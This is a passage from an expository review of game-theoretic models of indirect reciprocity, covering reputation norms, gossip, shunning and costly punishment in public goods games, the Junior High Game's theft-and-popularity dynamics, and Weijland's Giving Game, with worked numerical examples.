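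### Generosity in acting and judging

Players could also respond to errors by being more forgiving. In the simulations in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, players who were generous in acting sometimes helped when their norm required them to refuse, and those who were generous in judging sometimes gave a good reputation when their norm required a bad one.

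The table shows the results for Standing when observers misread 5% of acts. As before, a third of the players followed the norm, a third always helped and a third never helped. The generous judges overlooked 5% of the acts they would otherwise have condemned.

| | Standing players think each other bad | Standing players think free riders good |
|---|---|---|
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Generous judging | 12.5% | 13.9% |
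| Generous acting | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judging made opinions less accurate on both counts and under all eight norms. If Dan privately forgives a free rider, he will help the free rider and then think badly of Ada when she refuses to do the same, even though she has no way of knowing that he changed his mind.

Generous acting works better under Standing than under Stern Judging because every gift earns a good reputation under Standing, while under Stern Judging a player who helps someone with a bad reputation loses their own good one. Generous acting increased cooperation in a few cases but never brought it close to full cooperation.

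Generosity works better with simpler norms. Generous Scoring is a version of image scoring in which players also help bad scorers with a probability of about 1 − c/b. With b = 4 and c = 2, they help bad scorers half the time. A good score then brings extra help worth 2, which equals what a player gives up by helping, so players no longer lose by refusing a bad scorer. But Murase and Hilbe point out that every other strategy earns the same payoff. Free riders or unconditional helpers can therefore become more common by chance, so Generous Scoring is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

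Forgiveness causes less disagreement if everyone forgives the same player at the same time. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, studied a model with public reputations in which observers sometimes update the recipient's reputation instead of the donor's. Under a forgiving norm, a bad player becomes good again after a good player refuses to help them.

This raised cooperation, but it also let free riders regain a good reputation without giving anything. If half of all updates concern recipients, the forgiving norm is stable only if b is more than about twice c. Under an unforgiving norm, b needs to be only slightly larger than c.

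### Gossip and rating bodies

Gossip can reduce disagreement directly. Murase and Hilbe analyse a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which each player first judges every other player by one observed act. Players then meet in random pairs, and one adopts the other's opinion of a third player. Even copying a mistaken opinion helps, because the two players then agree.

A little gossip can make Stern Judging stable. By Murase and Hilbe's formulas, if 2% of judgements are wrong and b/c = 5, gossip has to remove about 11% of the disagreement that independent observers would have. With the same error rate and b/c = 2, it has to remove about 27%. A larger benefit makes Stern Judging easier to sustain, but it makes Simple Standing unstable when everyone observes and nobody gossips.

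Stability does not guarantee much cooperation, though. With b/c = 5 and just enough gossip for stability, players think well of only about 56% of the others and refuse the rest. Cooperation reaches 90% only if gossip removes more than half of the disagreement.

Players in this model lose nothing by gossiping, and they pass on the opinions they really hold. Murase and Hilbe note that players may lose something by sharing opinions. They also consider only deviants who act differently, not those who judge by a different rule.

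Disagreement would disappear if a rating body published one verdict on each player for everyone to use. If the body follows Stern Judging and gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, then under Murase and Hilbe's condition for public assessment, the norm is stable as long as b is more than about 1.11 times c, and players cooperate 95% of the time. When observers instead judged privately with the same error rate, their opinions under Stern Judging became random.

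In 2025, Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact stability conditions that hold for any error rate and cover errors in both acting and judging. Their proof assumes public assessment, so it supports shared ratings but does not show whether graded scores or generosity can make private assessment stable.

Someone still has to watch and judge the players. If supporting this work reduces a player's own payoff, players can use the ratings without contributing, which can undermine cooperation. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, propose giving a bad reputation to anyone who does not contribute to the assessment system. Discriminators then refuse to help them. In their model, this rule stabilizes cooperation under a broad range of conditions.

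### Who observes whom

How well opinions agree also depends on who sees each encounter. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) says that reputations become uncorrelated and incoherent if too few people observe each encounter. Hilbe and colleagues expect networks to increase disagreement if players see only encounters in their own neighbourhood, because their neighbours may see different ones.

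A network can also help if people who deal with each other have contacts in common, which sociologists call social closure. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tested its effect in simulations of 240 players, each linked at random to about 24 others. Linked players played the prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. From time to time, players copied the most successful of their contacts.

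Players who used "connected reciprocity" treated a partner the way the partner had last treated someone they both knew. Players who used "unconnected reciprocity" looked at how the partner had treated any of the partner's own contacts. Connected reciprocity took over the population more often in most of the conditions tested, even when fewer players started with it. Cooperation was highest in mixed populations, in which half of the players started with connected reciprocity and a quarter with unconnected reciprocity. However, everyone ended up cooperating when half of the players started with unconnected reciprocity and none with connected reciprocity.

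Righi and Takács also ran simulations on a regular network of tightly linked groups of four. Connected reciprocity had a smaller advantage there because partners usually shared contacts, and players who asked about any of them still got reliable information.

Stern Judging died out in every simulation. Righi and Takács attribute this to its complexity, which can trap players in cycles of misinterpretation. Their set-up also put it at a disadvantage, because players with no history to go on chose their first moves at random, so many began by refusing people who had done nothing wrong.

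These simulations support closure, but they do not measure how far opinions agreed, so they do not show that agreement was the reason it worked. When Righi and Takács added players who copied a partner's last move towards them and remembered it perfectly, this direct reciprocity came to dominate without needing reports from third parties. Indirect reciprocity could take over only when those players were left out or had unreliable memories.

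## Reputation and punishment in public goods games: theory

In a donation game, Ada can refuse to help Ben without harming anyone else. She cannot do this in a public goods game, because everyone gets the same share of the pot. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora can each pay 1 into a pot that doubles. If Ada keeps her 1 to avoid helping Ben, he gets 2/3 less, but so does Cora.

| Who pays | Ada earns | Ben earns | Cora earns |
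|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada and Cora | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Only Cora | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ada responds to Ben's free riding by keeping her own money, Ben's payoff falls by 0.67, but so does Cora's, even though Cora contributed. Ada gains 0.33, so an onlooker cannot tell whether she is punishing Ben or copying him. According to Roberts, this difficulty is why reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups.

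A fine affects only the player who didn't contribute, but the punisher has to pay to impose it. In 2001, Henrich and Boyd described how second-order free riders, who pay into the pot but leave the punishing to others, earn more than the punishers do. The free riders would lose this advantage if punishing someone saved the punisher money.

### Shutting free riders out of mutual aid

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, found such a punishment by adding a second game. In the first stage of their model, each of n group members can give up C to create a larger benefit B, which the other members share. In the second stage, the group plays a game of mutual aid like Sugden's. In each period, one member is in need, and each of the others can give up c to provide that member with a benefit b. Another period follows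 with probability w, so the second stage lasts 1/(1 − w) periods on average.

Members who do not contribute in the first stage are in bad standing for life. Contributors who later fail to help someone in good standing lose their good standing only until they next help. The permanent penalty simplifies the mathematics, but free riding on the public good must damage a reputation more than one missed act of help does, or members would have little reason to contribute.

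Panchanathan and Boyd compared three strategies. Defectors never contribute or help. Cooperators contribute and then help everyone. Shunners contribute and then help only members in good standing. When Cooperators and Shunners intend to help, they fail by mistake with probability e.

In a group of Shunners, a Defector saves C but gets no help in the second stage. Defectors therefore cannot invade if

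**[(n − 1)/n] × [(1 − e)/(1 − w)] × (b − c)(1 − we) > C.**

The left side is a Shunner's net gain from mutual aid. In a group of 100 with b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.95, the game lasts 20 periods on average. A member needs help 0.2 times on average and receives 2 from each of the 99 others each time, for an average total of 39.6. She also helps others 19.8 times on average, at a cost of 1 each time. Her net gain is 19.8, or 17.9 if members fail to help by mistake 5% of the time. In this example C is 5, so a Defector gives up 17.9 to save 5.

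Shunners lose nothing by punishing because, as in pairwise games with standing, a Shunner who refuses to help a free rider saves the cost of helping, c, and stays in good standing. Shunners therefore earn more than Cooperators as long as mutual aid continues, helping has a cost, and members sometimes make mistakes.

Mistakes keep a few members in bad standing even when no Defectors are left. If punishers use fines, they have to keep paying to impose them, which gives second-order free riders an advantage. A punisher who shuns a member in bad standing instead saves c, but the group still loses b − c each time a member withholds help. Keeping track of reputations may also take effort, which would bring back the free-rider problem that Sasaki and colleagues studied.

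Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out players who accept aid in the second stage but never give it. In his simplified version, cooperation breaks down once they appear. The objection's force depends on how long mutual aid lasts. With only one period, nobody can respond to a refusal. In the example above, however, a contributor who never helped would lose her good standing in the first period unless she were the one in need. She would get about 1.9 from mutual aid, compared with a Shunner's 17.9.

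A more lasting worry is that the stability condition does not include B. Shunning can enforce any behaviour if members would lose more by being excluded than by complying, even if the behaviour harms the group. Members of the group above would still give up 5 each to create a benefit of 1.

The link between the two games is also hard to establish, because a few Shunners cannot spread in a population of Defectors if groups form at random. If players meet their own type slightly more often than chance, as relatives do, Shunners can spread, and a longer period of mutual aid makes this easier.

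But Panchanathan and Boyd think mutual aid probably evolved first, without any link to public goods. The first Shunners would then appear among "Reciprocators", who base their help in the second stage on standing but ignore what happened in the first. The Shunners refuse to help the Reciprocators because the Reciprocators did not contribute. The Reciprocators see these refusals as unjustified and stop helping the Shunners. With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.95, a rare Shunner loses aid worth 18 in addition to C. In this case, a longer period of mutual aid makes it harder for Shunners to spread.

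Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance fluctuations or competition between groups could carry a population over this barrier. If the public good is worth more than it costs and Shunners can resist Defectors, the share of the population that Shunners need to displace Reciprocators is less than half.

The model also assumes that all members know each other's full history and interpret it the same way. *Linkage based on the kandori norm successfully sustains cooperation in social dilemmas* reports that linked cooperation is fragile when observers misperceive what others do. The study looked among the norms proposed for pairwise games for rules that better withstand such errors.

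### Judging players inside the group game

Players without a second game can judge each other by how they behave in the public goods game itself. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which norms make this possible, mainly in groups of three. After each game, an observer judges every player, and the whole population adopts those judgments.

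A player's two co-players can both have good reputations, both have bad ones, or have one of each. Since the player's own reputation can also be good or bad, there are six situations. A norm classifies both paying and not paying as good or bad in each situation, which makes 12 entries and 4,096 possible norms. A strategy specifies whether to pay in each situation, so there are 64 strategies. Wei and colleagues tested all 262,144 pairs of norms and strategies to find which strategies no rare alternative could invade.

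They found 128 pairs that keep cooperation high and remain stable even when the pot multiplies contributions by only 1.1. The norms in these pairs share five entries.

| Own reputation | Co-players | Verdict if player pays | Verdict if player does not | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Both good | Good | Bad | Pays |
| Good | One good, one bad | Free | Good | Does not pay |
| Good | Both bad | Free | Free | Depends on the norm |
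| Bad | Both good | Good | Bad | Pays |
| Bad | One good, one bad | Free | Free | Depends on the norm |
| Bad | Both bad | Free | Free | Depends on the norm |

The seven free entries give 2⁷ = 128 norms, and each norm has exactly one stable cooperative strategy. Wei and colleagues summarize the shared entries as "all good, help; one bad, halt". With two players, this rule reduces to what the leading eight have in common.

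Suppose Ben has a bad reputation and meets Ada and Cora, who both have good ones. Ada sees one good co-player and one bad one, so she keeps her money, and Cora does the same. If Ben never pays, all three earn 0. If he lost his good reputation by mistake and follows the norm, he pays because both his co-players are good. He loses 0.33, Ada and Cora gain 0.67 each, and Ben's reputation is good again.

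Under this rule, Ada and Cora still lose the benefits of cooperating with each other, as in the first example. But they keep their good reputations, so nobody treats them as free riders in the next game. Groups also rarely have to stop cooperating if few players have bad reputations.

To keep free riders from gaining an advantage, good players must stop contributing even when only one co-player is bad. When free riders are rare, almost every group that contains one also has two good players. If those two contribute, the free rider earns 1.33, while everyone else in the population earns about 1. A norm of stopping only when two players are bad would almost never affect him. Groups with two bad co-players seldom form, so the verdicts on them can vary.

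Errors lower payoffs under this rule. If Ada fails to pay by mistake, the group loses her payment, and in her next game each of her two co-players withholds a payment. One mistake therefore leads to about three missed payments, and one undeserved bad reputation leads to two. With every error rate at 2%, the 128 pairs achieve slightly more than 90% of the payoff from full cooperation.

Other pairs are also stable when the multiplier is large, but they stop being stable as it falls. Wei and colleagues counted the stable cooperative pairs at the same 2% error rates.

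| Multiplier | Stable cooperative pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

At a multiplier of 1.02, full cooperation earns each player only 0.02 per game, while a free rider earns 0.68 whenever two others contribute. He therefore earns more than he would under full cooperation if he can find such a group in about 3% of his games. Under Wei and colleagues' approximation, the 128 pairs fall into four classes that need multipliers above about 1.09, 1.07, 1.04 and 1.01, so only the last class meets its threshold at 1.02.

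The 24 surviving norms are the strictest. Under them, good players also keep their money when both co-players are bad, and a bad player cannot regain a good reputation in a group with one good co-player and one bad one.

Wei and colleagues' rule is necessary only for cooperation that stays high and survives when the gains from it are small. They call the rule necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but by their own count, 528 of the 656 pairs at a multiplier of 2 do not follow it.

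They found the same pattern in groups of four, where 2,048 pairs follow the rule. The rule could be more of a problem in much larger groups. If 4% of players have bad reputations, a player has exactly one bad co-player in about 8% of games in a group of three, but in about 26% in a group of ten. Good players in the larger group would therefore often have to stop paying.

### When good reputations collapse

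A stable norm does not guarantee that a population will reach the cooperative state. Under third-order norms for pairs, the share of good reputations settles at one level, wherever it starts. Under 12 of the 128 group norms, it can settle at either of two levels, one with mostly good reputations and one with almost none, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts.

These 12 norms make it hard for bad players to recover when good players are scarce. A bad player stays bad after meeting two bad co-players, whatever he does. He also stays bad if he refuses to pay in a group with one good co-player and one bad one. Under the strictest of the 12, he can recover only by paying when both co-players are good.

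Let h be the share of players with good reputations. The chance that both co-players are good is h², which is 81% when h is 90% but 0.25% when h is 5%. Good players keep losing their reputations through errors. When h is small, halving it halves the number of players who lose a good reputation but cuts the number who regain one to about a quarter. Below some value of h, losses therefore exceed recoveries and good reputations disappear.

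In a pairwise game, a bad player needs to meet only one good recipient to recover, which happens with probability h. Halving h halves both losses and recoveries, so the population can recover from a low h if errors are rare.

Suppose, in Wei and colleagues' equations, that observers wrongly give a bad reputation to 5% of players who deserve a good one, and a good reputation to 0.01% of players who deserve a bad one. If nobody fails to pay by mistake, the tipping point under one of the strictest norms is where about 5% of players have good reputations. A population that starts above it ends up with about 94% in good standing, and one that starts below it ends up with almost none. The tipping point is higher if players often fail to pay by mistake.

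This example depends on very lopsided errors, with mistaken bad verdicts 500 times as likely as mistaken good ones. Under one norm that Wei and colleagues examined closely, the second state disappeared when the ratio was 20 or less. Mistaken good verdicts help free riders while cooperation is high, but after a collapse they create the first good players, and others can regain their own reputations by helping them. Norms that let bad players recover in mixed groups also reduce the danger, though they need a somewhat higher multiplier to keep free riders out.

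### What a fine adds to a bad reputation

Shunning and halting both punish by withholding something. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) asked whether a population with reputations would do better if players could also impose fines. In their version of the donation game, donors had a third option, punishment, which lowered their own payoff by α and the recipient's by β.

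Among 576 combinations of second-order norms and rules for acting, only two of the rules supported stable cooperation. Under both, donors help good recipients, but under one they refuse to help bad recipients and under the other they punish them.

Norms that support punishment give a bad reputation to any donor who merely refuses to help, even if the recipient is bad. This deals with second-order free riders, because a player who avoids the cost of punishing will be punished next.

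Reputations are public in this model, but with probability μ the population assigns the wrong one. Let q = 1 − 2μ, so that q is 1 if reputations are always right and 0 if they are random. The stability conditions are:

- for refusing bad recipients: q > c/b
- for punishing bad recipients: q > c/(b + β) and q > α/(b + β)

Punishing can tolerate more errors because a player with a bad reputation pays a fine of β in addition to losing a gift worth b.

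Errors mean that at any time some players have bad reputations, and fining them uses up resources. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) gives the average payoffs as (1 − μ)(b − c) with refusal and (1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β) with punishment, so refusal is better for the population whenever it is stable. Punishment can be the best option only if there are too many errors for refusal to work, but players then fine each other so often that they might do better not to cooperate at all.

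Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2.

| Share of reputations that are wrong | Stable rule with the highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Help the good, refuse the bad |
| 25% to 28.6% | Help the good, punish the bad |
| Above 28.6% | Never help |

Even within the narrow middle range, players earn at most 0.125 per encounter on average, compared with 1 without errors. Raising the fine to 2.5 eliminates the range.

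A population can remain stuck with punishment after punishment has stopped being useful. But when Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups with different norms and let players move to the group that earned more, the more efficient norm quickly replaced the other. Milinski reports that in experiments, access to reputations makes people punish less, but they still fine free riders.

The result does not transfer directly to public goods games. In the donation game, players can refuse to donate instead of imposing a fine, which affects only the intended target and takes little from their own payoff. But in a public goods game without a second stage, refusing to contribute also hurts those who contribute.

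### Errors that make fines worthwhile

Murase found a much wider role for punishment by modelling a different kind of error. In his model, observers can mistake a refusal for help, as they might if free riders disguise what they do, and they recognize a refusal with probability ξ. If other errors are very rare, refusing to help bad recipients is stable when ξb > c, and punishing them is stable when ξ(b + β) > c and b + β > α.

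With the same numbers as before, refusal works only if observers recognize more than half of all refusals, while punishment works if they recognize more than a quarter. Between those values, punishment is the best stable rule, and players earn nearly as much as they would with full cooperation.

When free riding goes undetected, the free rider keeps a good reputation and others go on helping him. Players therefore rarely have to punish anyone, and fines do little damage. A large fine still deters free riding because the few who are caught lose a great deal. When the population assigns reputations wrongly, by contrast, many players who helped as they should are also fined.

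*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about missing information. In one of its models, a recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown to both the donor and the observers. Cooperation then requires everyone to help unknown recipients as if they were good, which the paper compares to the legal presumption of innocence. If the chance of knowing a reputation is k, refusing to help bad recipients is stable only when kb > c. Punishing them changes the condition to k(b + β) > c, so cooperation can survive with less information. Because everyone still cooperates, nobody has to punish in practice.

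Failing to see a donor's action, by contrast, does not change the conditions for stability if the donor keeps the old reputation. Observers judge each player less often, but each judgment lasts longer and so has more influence on future payoffs. These effects cancel out exactly, provided players stay in the game for a long time and everyone shares the same opinions.

Kim and Murase compared these cases with three kinds of error from earlier work.

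| What goes wrong | b/c needed for cooperation | Does costly punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act and the old reputation stands | Unchanged | Not needed |
| The recipient's reputation is unknown | Higher | Yes |
| The population assigns a wrong reputation | Higher | No |
| A donor means to help but fails | Higher | No |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | Higher | Yes |

Punishment helps when an error lets free riders escape notice but leaves cooperation high, and does harm when the error gives players bad reputations through no choice of their own, because punishers must then act often.

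Cooperation can also depend on whether players punish those who wronged them (direct punishment) or those who wronged others (indirect punishment). *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (2025) found that indirect punishment does better on networks only in a narrow range, where the cost and fine are both low and the fine is slightly larger than the cost. This held both in a mild dilemma, where 56% of players cooperated without punishment, and in a severe one, where none did.

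The models of reputation and punishment by Murase and by Kim and Murase both assume public assessment. Murase suggests that costly punishment might be especially useful when opinions are private, because it could help observers tell free riders from players with a good reason to refuse. Both kinds of player may keep their money, but one who pays to punish a free rider is clearly not trying to save it. An observer who thinks well of the punished player would still see an unjustified attack.

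## A token game with theft in which popular players count for more

In the previous section's models of fines, a punisher always loses something. In the Junior High Game (JHG), an attacker gains whatever the victim loses, so players can benefit from punishing others, and also from robbing someone who has done nothing wrong. Popular players have more power to do either. Skaggs and colleagues describe these effects in a few equations, which can be used to calculate when players do best to give, keep or steal.

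### How popularity changes

Each round, every player receives two new tokens for each player in the game, so in a game of eight everyone has 16. The number only limits how finely players can divide their tokens. The effect of a move depends on its weight, which is the share of tokens a player puts into it times the player's popularity. A player with a popularity of 200 who gives away half her tokens gives a weight of 100, the same as a player with a popularity of 100 who gives away all of hers.

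At the end of the round, each player's popularity changes as follows:

**new popularity = 0.8 × old popularity + 0.2 × (0.95K + 1.3G + 1.6T − 1.6L)**

- K is the weight of the tokens the player kept.
- G is the weight of the tokens others gave to the player.
- T is the weight of the player's own attacks that got through.
- L is the weight of other players' attacks on the player that got through.

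The update rate of 0.2 sets how fast popularity responds to new moves. Skaggs and colleagues chose a multiplier above 1 for giving to represent the gains from trade. They usually give a token the most power when it is used to take and the least when it is kept.

Kept tokens block theft by cancelling an equal weight of attack:

**attack that gets through = total weight of the attacks − weight of the tokens the victim kept**

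If the defence is at least as strong as the attack, nothing gets through. Otherwise, the attackers divide the gain in proportion to the weight each put in. Suppose Ada and Ben are both at 100, and Ben attacks with all his tokens while Ada keeps 30% of hers. A weight of 70 gets through, so Ada loses 0.2 × 1.6 × 70 = 22.4 points and Ben gains the same amount. Only Ada's own tokens count towards her defence, and they earn her the 0.95 even if the attack succeeds.

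Skaggs and colleagues express the same rule as a running record of how much each player has raised or lowered every other player's popularity. Each round, 80% of the old record carries over. A full gift from a player with a popularity of 100 adds 26 points at first but less than 3 points after ten rounds, so players have to keep trading to stay popular. Popularity cannot fall below 0.

### One round between two players

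Suppose Ada and Ben both start at 100 and each put all their tokens to one use. The table gives Ada's new popularity first, then Ben's.

| | Ben gives | Ben keeps | Ben steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada gives | 106, 106 | 80, 125 | 48, 138 |
| Ada keeps | 125, 80 | 99, 99 | 99, 80 |
| Ada steals | 138, 48 | 80, 99 | 80, 80 |

Both players carry over 80 points whatever they do. A full gift adds 26 for the recipient, and keeping everything adds 19. If Ben steals from Ada while she gives to him, he gains 32 from the theft and 26 from her gift, while she loses 32. If they steal from each other, the thefts cancel out. A thief who targets an equally popular player who keeps everything gains nothing for the tokens he spends.

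Ben does best to steal if the other player gives, and to keep if the other player keeps or steals. Mutual keeping is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only outcome that neither player can improve on by changing just their own move.

Dividing the tokens among several uses does not change this. Giving earns a player nothing that round, so neither gives. If Ada keeps a share k of her tokens and attacks with the rest, and Ben keeps a possibly different share of his and attacks with the rest, the weight that gets through is equal in both directions, so each steals the same amount from the other. Ada ends with 80 + 19k, which is highest when she keeps everything.

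In donation game terms, b is 26 and c is 19. The ratio c/b is 0.73, so by Nowak's condition for pairs, discriminators would need to know nearly three quarters of all reputations to keep defectors out. The condition assumes that defectors can only refuse to give, but in the JHG they can also steal.

The difference between 106 and 99 compounds. Two players who always give to each other gain 6% a round and reach about 321 after 20 rounds, while two who always keep lose 1% a round and fall to 82.

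### How much defence is enough

A player who keeps everything is safe from an equally popular thief but contributes nothing to trade. A smaller reserve can deter a thief who could gain from trading instead. Suppose Ben can either rob Ada or give her all his tokens and receive a full gift in return. The repaid gift is worth 26 points to him. If Ada keeps a share k of her tokens, robbing her is worth 32(1 − k), which is less than 26 when k is above 18.75%.

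In a game of eight, that is exactly three of Ada's 16 tokens. If she and Ben both keep this reserve and give each other the rest, they each reach 104.7 instead of 106, so the reserve lowers each player's score by 1.3 points a round. But it protects Ada only if Ben expects her to repay him. If he would otherwise keep his tokens and gain 19, she has to hold back about 41%, or seven tokens.

Even keeping every token fails to protect a player from a much more popular thief. A player more than about 2.5 times as popular as someone who keeps everything does better by attacking than by keeping. If their popularities are 300 and 100, the attacker ends at 304, compared with 297 if it keeps, and the victim drops to 35.

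Weaker players can achieve the same by attacking together. If three players at 100 attack a keeper at 100, each attacker ends at 101.3, which is more than they would get by keeping but less than the 106 from trading. Attacking is better than trading only if at least six such players take part. In an example from Skaggs and Crandall, one player attacks a keeper for four rounds without success and quickly loses popularity. When another thief joins in, their combined attack succeeds and both gain somewhat.

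One successful theft can leave a victim unable to defend herself. After Ben robs Ada in the two-player game, his popularity is 138, nearly three times her 48. Even if she then keeps all her tokens, he does slightly better by attacking again than by keeping his, and her popularity falls to 19. Ada therefore needs a defence ready before the first attack, or someone to help her.

Other players cannot add their tokens to Ada's defence, but they can attack Ben. When Ben steals with all his tokens, he keeps none to protect himself. If Cora is at 100 and attacks him in the same round, she gains 32, which is 6 more than a repaid gift would bring. In this case, unlike with costly fines, nobody has an incentive to leave the punishing to others.

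However, players choose their moves at the same time, so Cora has to guess what Ben will do. If he keeps all his tokens, he blocks her attack completely and she falls to 80. She would also gain 32 by attacking Ada, the victim, if Ada kept nothing.

### Why popular partners are attractive

A full gift from a player at 200 adds 52 points, while one from a player at 100 adds 26. Players therefore have a reason to seek out popular partners, which they lack in the ordinary donation game, where every gift is worth b. A popular friend is also more useful against a thief, since an attack by a player at 200 has twice the weight of one by a player at 100.

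Suppose Dan is at 100 and gives all his tokens to Ben, who is at 200. The table shows how Dan's gain depends on Ben's response.

| What Ben does with his tokens | Ben's new popularity | Dan's new popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all of them to Dan | 186 | 132 |
| Gives Dan half and keeps half | 205 | 106 |
| Gives Dan half and the rest to another player at 100, who also gives Ben everything | 212 | 106 |
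| Keeps all of them | 224 | 80 |

Dan would also reach 106 by exchanging full gifts with someone at his own level, so Ben is the better partner only if he gives Dan more than half of his tokens. If Ben does that and Dan is his only partner, Ben gives away more than he receives.

Ben can gain popularity without exploiting anyone by either exchanging full gifts with another player at 200, which raises both to 212, or sharing his tokens between two partners at 100. Everyone in these exchanges becomes 6% more popular, so Ben remains twice as popular as Dan. When Ben gives everything to Dan, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4. Trade can therefore preserve inequality even if nobody steals and everyone repays what they receive.

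### Evolution with three levels of information

In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) studied how the amount agents know about each other affects which strategies survive in the JHG. They added a few agents with one strategy to a society that used another, then tracked both groups with replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. They also simulated societies that began with several strategies.

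At the first level of information, agents see and respond only to how the society as a whole behaves, like players in a public goods game. Agents who kept all their tokens invaded every other strategy that Skaggs and Crandall considered, and none of those strategies could displace them. This result matches the one-round equilibrium. A gift benefits the giver only if it brings something in return, and agents at this level cannot direct their gifts to those who repay.

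At the second level, agents remember how every other agent has treated them, so they can repay gifts, retaliate against attackers and defend themselves. Skaggs and Crandall explain in their study of human play that doing to others what they last did to you is an incomplete rule in the JHG, because an agent may receive more than it can repay and have to leave someone out, or receive less and have tokens to spare. In the simulations, the reciprocating strategies differed in how they used spare tokens.

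| Strategy | Use of spare tokens | Evolutionarily stable in pairwise tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Gives them to random agents | Yes |
| Preferential | Gives them to random agents, favouring influential ones | Yes |
| Strengthening | Gives them to random agents, favouring friends | No |
| Defensive | Keeps them | No |
| Aggressive | Attacks random agents | No |
| Random | Gives to some random agents and attacks others | No |
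| Parasite | Does not reciprocate; attacks one victim with all its tokens, then moves on | Yes |

Societies of Cooperative or Preferential agents were the most productive at this level. Agents can therefore favour the influential and still maintain stable cooperation, at least if they first repay what they have received. This does not show that cooperation could survive if everyone simply gave to the most popular.

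Skaggs and Crandall report that parasites settled at 30% to 40% of the population and coexisted with cooperative agents indefinitely. Mixed societies that started without parasites moved towards cooperation, while those that started with them kept a variety of strategies.

A simple calculation shows why parasites are hard to eliminate. Suppose everyone is at 100, some players rob random victims, and the rest exchange full gifts with one another and keep nothing for defence. Thieves gain 32 points a round and traders gain 26, and both lose the same amount to theft on average, so thieves do better by 6 points however common they are.

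Traders therefore need to defend themselves or retaliate. If each victim faces no more than one thief, traders earn as much as thieves when they keep 24% of their tokens. Keeping 18.75% is enough to make robbing someone no better than receiving a full gift, but traders have to keep a little more than that to match thieves' earnings because holding back a reserve also means giving each other less. Two thieves who choose the same victim can overcome a larger reserve.

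Thieves also slow the growth of the whole society. Theft moves popularity from one player to another without adding any, and the tokens used for it can't be traded. If nobody keeps any tokens, total popularity grows only when gifts make up more than 77% of the weight of all moves. A society in which 30% to 40% of players used all their tokens for theft would shrink by about 2% to 4% a round, even if everyone else gave all their tokens away. It could still grow if the thieves were much less popular than the others, because their moves would then carry less weight.

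### When everyone can see who robs whom

At the third level, agents also observe how others treat each other, so they can use indirect reciprocity. They can also take sides, for instance by treating a friend's enemy as an enemy. Skaggs and Crandall found that these societies were highly productive and mostly cooperative, and that agents faced pressure to adopt the prevailing norm. Which norm prevailed depended heavily on the starting conditions.

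Some of these norms permitted robbing the weak, and under them agents often did best by cooperating most of the time and occasionally attacking someone weaker. More information let agents coordinate on whom they could safely rob as well as whom to protect, so it did not eliminate theft.

Shunning can also enforce harmful rules in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, but in the JHG theft benefits the individual thief as well. If others will not retaliate on behalf of a weak player, an agent who does not steal from that player gives up an easy gain and gets nothing in return.

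Skaggs and Crandall also report that societies dominated by exploiters were often the most productive. This is surprising because theft adds nothing to total popularity. One possible explanation is that agents who expect attacks only on the weak can keep fewer tokens for defence and trade more.

The equations that Skaggs and colleagues published in 2024 suggest another possibility. They prevent a victim's popularity from falling below 0 but do not limit the thief's gain. A thief at 300 who robs an undefended player at 100 gains 96 points, although the victim had only 80 left to lose. If the simulations used these equations without a limit, robbing very weak players would create popularity out of nothing, and high productivity would be partly an artefact of the rules.

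Neither explanation can be tested against the published results. Skaggs and Crandall published the study as a three-page extended abstract and do not report how many agents or rounds they simulated, how they measured productivity, or which strategies they compared at the third level. Their finding that theft can survive alongside cooperation fits the game's arithmetic, but the 30% to 40% figure and the claim about productivity need a fuller account.

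### The Giving Game

*The Giving Game* (Weijland, 2021) uses a much simpler game to show that players can also exclude others without stealing from them. The players share a single token. Whoever holds it must pass it to another player, who then scores a point. Each player passes the token to whoever has given it to them most often, rewarding that player in the hope of getting it back.

If nobody has received anything before, the first player chooses someone at random. That player has now received only from the first player, so they pass the token back. The two then pass it to each other forever.

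Weijland proved that the game ends this way whatever the players' earlier history. The table shows one of his examples, with players named Ada, Ben, Cora and Dan.

| | From Ada | From Ben | From Cora | From Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada has received | – | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben has received | 2 | – | 7 | 5 |
| Cora has received | 1 | 0 | – | 5 |
| Dan has received | 9 | 2 | 1 | – |

Ada starts with the token and passes it to Ben, who has given to her most often. For the same reason, Ben passes it to Cora, Cora to Dan, and Dan to Ada. The token keeps going round the group, and Dan gives to Ada once per lap. After three laps, he has given to her four times, as often as Ben has. She may choose Ben once more, but by the end of the fourth lap Dan is ahead. Ada then passes the token to Dan. He has received from her more than from anyone else, so he passes it back, and Ben and Cora never receive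 it again.

Ben and Cora passed on the token every time they had it, so they were no less generous than the other two. They also cannot get back in by giving, because they have nothing left to give.

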